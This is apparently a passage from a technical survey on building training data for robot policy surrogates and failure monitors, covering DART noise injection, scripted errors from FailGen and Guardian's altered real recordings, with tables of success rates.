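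A more basic limitation of training a tool on generated images is that the game can't be continued from them. The agent's response to an image provides the label for training a surrogate, but a developer can't find out whether the agent would have survived without rebuilding the scene in a simulator.

### Noise added to good runs

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) slightly alters each action an expert chooses while demonstrating a task before the robot carries it out, so the expert has to correct for the result. The learner trains on the actions the expert intended, so its training data includes both off-course states and how to recover from them. A developer could train a surrogate this way, with the agent as the expert.

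The noise should resemble the mistakes that the learner will make. Let $e_t$ be the difference between the learner's action and the expert's at step $t$. The method estimates the spread of these differences over $T$ steps,

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t} e_t e_t^\top$$

and draws random noise with that spread, scaled up or down. If a surrogate of a delivery robot steers badly but gets the speed right, nearly all the noise goes into the steering.

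Four people used the method to teach a real robot to push objects aside and reach a bottle. Each trained robot learned from 40 demonstrations. The robots succeeded 49% of the time without noise, 79% when the researchers tripled the estimated variance, and 72% when they multiplied it by six. In simulated walking tasks, untuned noise of equal size in every direction did poorly.

The tuned noise matched the results of DAgger, which collects data by letting the learner act, and caused less disruption. For a simulated humanoid, it lowered the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, while DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the expert. The method is safe because it stays close to the usual path, so it would prepare a surrogate for small deviations but would be unlikely to take the gridworld agent into another room.

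### Scripted errors as training data for monitors

Developers of robot monitors can insert specific errors into successful runs. *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) describes FailGen, a program that introduces seven kinds of error into simulated tasks. For example, the gripper fails to close, lets an object slip, picks up the wrong object or does the steps in the wrong order. The program tries each error at every key point of a task, and the simulator checks whether the task fails. This produced 49,000 training examples from 79 tasks.

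A vision-language model trained on these examples correctly distinguished success from failure in 70% of cases on new tasks in the same simulator, 100% in a second simulator and 64% on a real robot. The 100% figure comes from only 130 cases, and FailGen also created the failures among them. Duan and colleagues note that the model's explanations stay close to the kinds of failure on the list.

Developers can't assume that a perturbed replay failed without checking its outcome, because many inserted errors do no harm. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), 580 of 822 perturbed replays (71%) still succeeded. *FailureGen* (2026) transfers the motion of a recorded failure to a new scene and generates a video of the result. The outcome matters here too, because the motion may lead to a different failure or to a success.

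The advantage of scripted errors over natural failures is that the developer knows when the error occurred. In *World Models Dream of Success*, every natural failure the researchers collected ran to the 300-step limit, so its length did not show when things went wrong.

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) combined scripted errors in a simulator with altered recordings of real robots. They could not rerun the real robots, so they kept most of the images and changed the instruction. A recording of a robot correctly moving a cup becomes a failure if the instruction now asks for a bowl. In other cases, they replaced the final image with the first, so that nothing appears to have changed. The labels are reliable, but neither method can show a physical error that the robot did not make, such as dropping the cup.

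They tested the monitor on three sets of real-world recordings that it had not trained on:

| Training data | RoboFail | UR5-Fail | RoboVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure data | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Simulated errors only | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Altered real recordings only | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Both | 78% | 83% | 85% |

Each source alone helped on some of the three sets and hurt on others, while the two together helped on all three. Variety is a likely reason, but combining the sources also gave more data, and the researchers found that accuracy rose with the amount of data.

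Pacaud and colleagues then let the monitor stop a real robot and make it try again. In half the runs, a person moved an object or swapped it for the wrong one partway through.

| Monitor | Successes in 60 ordinary runs | Successes in 60 disturbed runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 9 |
| The same model without failure training | 28 | 25 |
| The trained monitor | 44 | 38 |

The untrained model made ordinary runs worse, probably because its false alarms interrupted good work. After training on scripted errors, it no longer made ordinary runs worse, and it helped more in disturbed runs. The disturbances were similar to errors in the training data, which included wrong objects and wrong placements, so the monitor might do worse on a kind of error that nobody had scripted.
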